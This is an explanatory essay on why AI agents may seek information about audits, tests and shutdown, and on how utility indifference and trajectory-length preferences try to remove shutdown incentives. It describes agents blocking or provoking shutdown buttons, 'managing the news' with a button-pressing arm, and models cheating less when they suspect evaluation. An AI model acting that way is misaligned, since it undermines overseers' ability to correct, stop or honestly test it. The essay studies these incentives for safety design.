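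## Wanting to know about audits and shutdown

An agent that asks for approval learns something about its plan. It may also want to learn about the oversight itself: whether the current session is a test, when someone will audit its work, or whether someone is about to switch it off. This interest can have three sources. The agent may care whether an audit takes place because the audit could change what happens to it. It may learn of the audit early enough to adjust its behaviour. It may also have a preference about when its uncertainty resolves.

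The first source is the agent's interest in whether the event happens, rather than in finding out about it. An agent that loses reward when it is off has a reason to prevent a shutdown even if it could never learn of one in advance.

### The three parts in one example

A variant of the 0-or-12 gamble lets us quantify each part. The agent receives 4 at the next step and 12 at the step after, but an audit has a 50% chance of shutting it down in between, in which case it receives 0 instead of 12. Either just before or just after receiving the 4, the agent learns whether it will be shut down. If it finds out in time, it can swap the job that yields 12 for a smaller one that yields 3 even after a shutdown.

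With γ = 0.9, an agent that maximises expected return values the late version at 0.9 × (4 + 0.9 × 6) = 8.46. Without any audit, the value would be 13.32, so the agent would give up as much as 4.86 to avoid the audit. Early news is worth nothing to it unless it can swap jobs, in which case the value rises to 9.68. The same calculations for the recursive agents give:

| Objective | Avoiding the audit | Adjusting to early news | Early news by itself |
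|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 4.86 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Nested exponential, κ = −0.1 | 6.24 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Nested exponential, κ = 0.1 | 3.48 | 0.68 | −0.13 |
| Recursive, φ(x) = √x | 7.29 | 1.63 | 1.66 |

For both exponential agents, the timing preference matters much less than adjusting or avoiding the audit. The risk-seeking one would otherwise prefer to hear late, but it wants the news early because it can use it. It would delay the news only if the smaller job were worth less than about 0.6. For the square-root agent, the timing premium is about as large as the gain from adjusting, but avoiding the audit matters more than four times as much as either.

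An observer who sees an agent trying to find out about an audit should therefore suspect the first two parts before the third.

### When only the date of the audit varies

The timing preference shows up alone when the audit's consequences are fixed. Suppose an agent has finished its work, and an auditor will find it either good or bad, with equal odds. Good work earns 10 at step 5 and bad work earns nothing. The auditor can report at any step up to the fifth, and the agent can do nothing in the meantime. The nested exponential objective applies the coefficient κγ^(5−m) to news that arrives at step m, so with γ = 0.9 the values today are:

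| κ | Report at step 1 | Report at step 3 | Report at step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.48 | 2.37 | 2.24 |
| 0 | 2.95 | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| 0.1 | 3.43 | 3.53 | 3.66 |

The risk-averse agent would give up as much as 0.23 to have the audit at step 1 instead of step 5, and the risk-seeking agent would give up the same amount to delay it until step 5.

Real audits seldom meet these conditions, because the consequences usually follow soon after the audit. Suppose an expected-return agent earns 1 at every step from step 1 onwards, and an audit has an even chance of shutting it down for good. An audit at step m lowers the agent's value by ½ × γ^m/(1 − γ), which is 4.50 at step 1 and 2.95 at step 5. The agent would give up as much as 1.55 to delay the audit from step 1 to step 5, even though it doesn't care when it learns the result. Delaying an audit is therefore poor evidence that an agent prefers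 to learn the result later, unless the delay leaves the timing of the consequences unchanged.

### A graphical test for useful news

A designer can sometimes rule out the second part, the use of the news, from a diagram of the situation alone. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show which variables affect which others. One variable is the agent's decision, some are payoffs, and an arrow from a variable into the decision means that the agent sees that variable before it chooses.

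To test whether a variable X is worth observing, the designer adds an arrow from X to the decision and looks at every path, in any direction, between X and the payoffs that the decision can affect. A path is blocked in either of two cases:

- It runs through the decision or something else the agent observes, and two arrows do not meet head to head there.
- Two arrows do meet head to head at some variable on it, and the agent observes neither that variable nor anything it affects.

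If every path is blocked, observing X has no value to an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever the probabilities and utilities are. If any path is open, observing X has value for some probabilities and utilities, so no test that uses the diagram alone can rule out more cases. Earlier researchers had proved the first claim, and Everitt and colleagues gave the first correct proof of the second.

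Their example is a program that predicts applicants' university grades. In their diagram, race affects grades only through the high school an applicant attended. Race therefore adds nothing to the prediction when the program is given the school, but it becomes worth knowing if the designer hides the school.

Applied to oversight, the test gives these answers:

| What the test or audit affects | Can knowing about it be useful? |
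|---|---|
| How much the agent's present behaviour earns | yes, for some numbers |
| Only a record that never influences a payoff | no |
| Only a payment for finished work, which the agent can no longer change | no |

In the last row, only the date of the report varied. The criterion gives "no" because the payment does not depend on the decision, but the recursive agents cared about the date. The criterion assumes expected utility, so it detects useful news but misses timing preferences.

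A companion criterion covers the first part, the interest in the event. An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if arrows lead from its decision to that variable and on to a payoff. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. It has an incentive to change users' opinions, since some opinions make clicks easier to predict. If the designer instead rewards the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, the path through opinions disappears.

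Both criteria cover only a single decision, and neither indicates how strong an incentive is. The test for useful news also can't handle a variable that the decision affects, such as an audit triggered by the agent's own conduct. The designer must also draw the diagram's arrows correctly, because a diagram that omits an effect of the audit may wrongly rule out an incentive.

### Compensating an agent for shutdown

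Some designers try to remove the agent's interest in shutdown by changing its objective. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) considers an AI that people can blow up if it turns against them. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator, so Armstrong proposes making it indifferent to the explosion.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) turn this into a small model. The agent acts, people choose whether to press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. It has a normal utility function, U_N, and a second one, U_S, that rewards shutting down. If it simply switches from U_N to U_S when people press the button, its incentives depend on the scale of U_S. Suppose carrying on is worth 5. If shutting down is worth 2, the agent has a reason to block the button, and if shutting down is worth 8, it has a reason to get the button pressed. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024)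 deliberately creates the second incentive by giving the agent shutdown as its goal. One objection is that such an agent would manipulate people into switching it off, but the paper argues that this problem is not so serious.

Utility indifference adds a correction f:

Button not pressed: U = U_N

Button pressed: U = U_S + f, where f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

The correction f adds the utility the agent would have expected from carrying on and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Both expectations depend on the agent's first action. The agent's expected utility is then the same whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely. Since f does not depend on the second action, the agent still shuts down when someone presses the button. Before that, it acts exactly like a U_N agent that is sure nobody will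 press it.

This also makes news about the button useless to the agent in itself. A warning that the button will be pressed cannot change the agent's first action, because the agent already plans as if there will be no press. The warning has value only if it also carries information about something else that U_N depends on.

The same property causes the first problem that Soares and colleagues describe. Suppose the agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Programming the machines to stop when someone presses the button takes effort, which lowers U_N slightly. The agent will not make that effort, however low U_S is if the machines keep running, because a worse shutdown raises f by as much as it lowers U_S.

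The second problem is that the agent can "manage the news". For example, if a fair coin gives U_N a value of 10 on heads and 0 on tails, watching it land has an expected value of 5. If the agent instead builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. E[U_N | not pressed] is then 10, so the agent prefers to build the arm. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this, and they consider the machinery problem harder to solve.

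Recursive agents add a third difficulty, which follows from the formula for f. Equal expected utilities make an agent indifferent only if it values gambles at their average. Suppose the coin lands after the moment for pressing the button and no arm is available. The correction makes a press worth a sure 5. The square-root agent values the coin at (½√10)² = 2.5, so it wants someone to press the button. The agent with φ(x) = x² values the coin at √50 ≈ 7.07, so it wants to prevent a press.

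A designer could fix this by setting the compensation equal to the agent's certainty equivalent. This would also remove any preference the agent has about when it learns whether the press will happen, because its value would be the same either way and there would be no uncertainty about value left to resolve. But the designer would need to know the agent's risk function, which may differ from the one in its training objective.

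### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Elliott Thornley changes the agent's preferences. Thornley's theorem in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) shows why ordinary preferences can lead an agent to prevent shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the theorem's six assumptions. The agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available. It prefers higher chances of better prospects, and it is indifferent to moving probability between prospects it ranks equally. It plans by working backwards from its last choice. It cares only about the prospects that result from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. An agent that meets these conditions acts on its preferences between those prospects, so if it prefers to keep running, it will tend to prevent shutdown.

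In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Such an agent prefers earning 10 in two steps to earning 5 in two steps, but has no preference between either of these and earning 4 in one step. Having no preference is different from ranking the options equally. An agent that ranked 10 in two steps equal to 4 in one would prefer the two-step option if the 10 were raised to 11, whereas an agent with no preference would still have none.

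Thornley shows that, with some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely each length is when it compares plans. As a simple illustration, let an agent score a plan by what it earns if it runs for one step and what it earns if it runs for two, with equal weight on each. A quick job pays 4 at the first step. A long job pays 10 at the second step and nothing if the agent shuts down before then. The scores are:

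Quick job: ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 4

Long job: ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5

The agent would not give up anything to cut the chance of an early shutdown from 90% to 10%, because the scores would stay the same. This indifference is the purpose of the design, but ignoring the odds of shutdown can make the agent less useful. If the chance really is 90%, the long job earns 1 on average and the quick job earns 4, and the agent still picks the long job.

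The agent also still has a reason to learn its shutdown date. If it learns the date before choosing, it takes the quick job when it has one step and the long job when it has two. This scores ½ × 4 + ½ × 10 = 7, which is 2 more than it would score without knowing. So this design removes the agent's reason to influence the date but not its reason to find it out, while utility indifference removes both, except where the date is relevant to something else.

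Scoring by length can also bring back the problem with the coin. Suppose the coin lands after the first step and pays 10 for heads or 0 for tails at the second. An agent that shuts down after tails raises its average over two-step trajectories from 5 to 10 and loses nothing on one-step trajectories. A designer would need a rule that does not reward the agent for ending trajectories early after bad luck.

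In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in grid worlds, reducing the reward for a trajectory length each time the agent chose it again. The agents learned to vary the length at random while still collecting rewards effectively within each length. This is some evidence that training can produce this pattern, but the grid worlds were far simpler than the work that language-model agents do.

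### How often models suspect a test

Current models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and discussed its findings on recent models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

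Anthropic used a stricter measure, counting an audit transcript only if evidence from inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts met this standard for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

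In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured such a change directly in a small experiment. When peralice added a line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same underlying model, cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice tried only one environment and calls the result very tentative.

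None of this shows a timing preference. A clean experiment would let the model choose between finding out early and finding out late, but these models only noticed signs of a test and gave up nothing to find out. In peralice's experiment, the information also changed what the model did, which points to the second part of the split. Even a model that looked for signs of a test might do so because the answer affects how it should behave, or because it learned from text that remarks about being tested are common.
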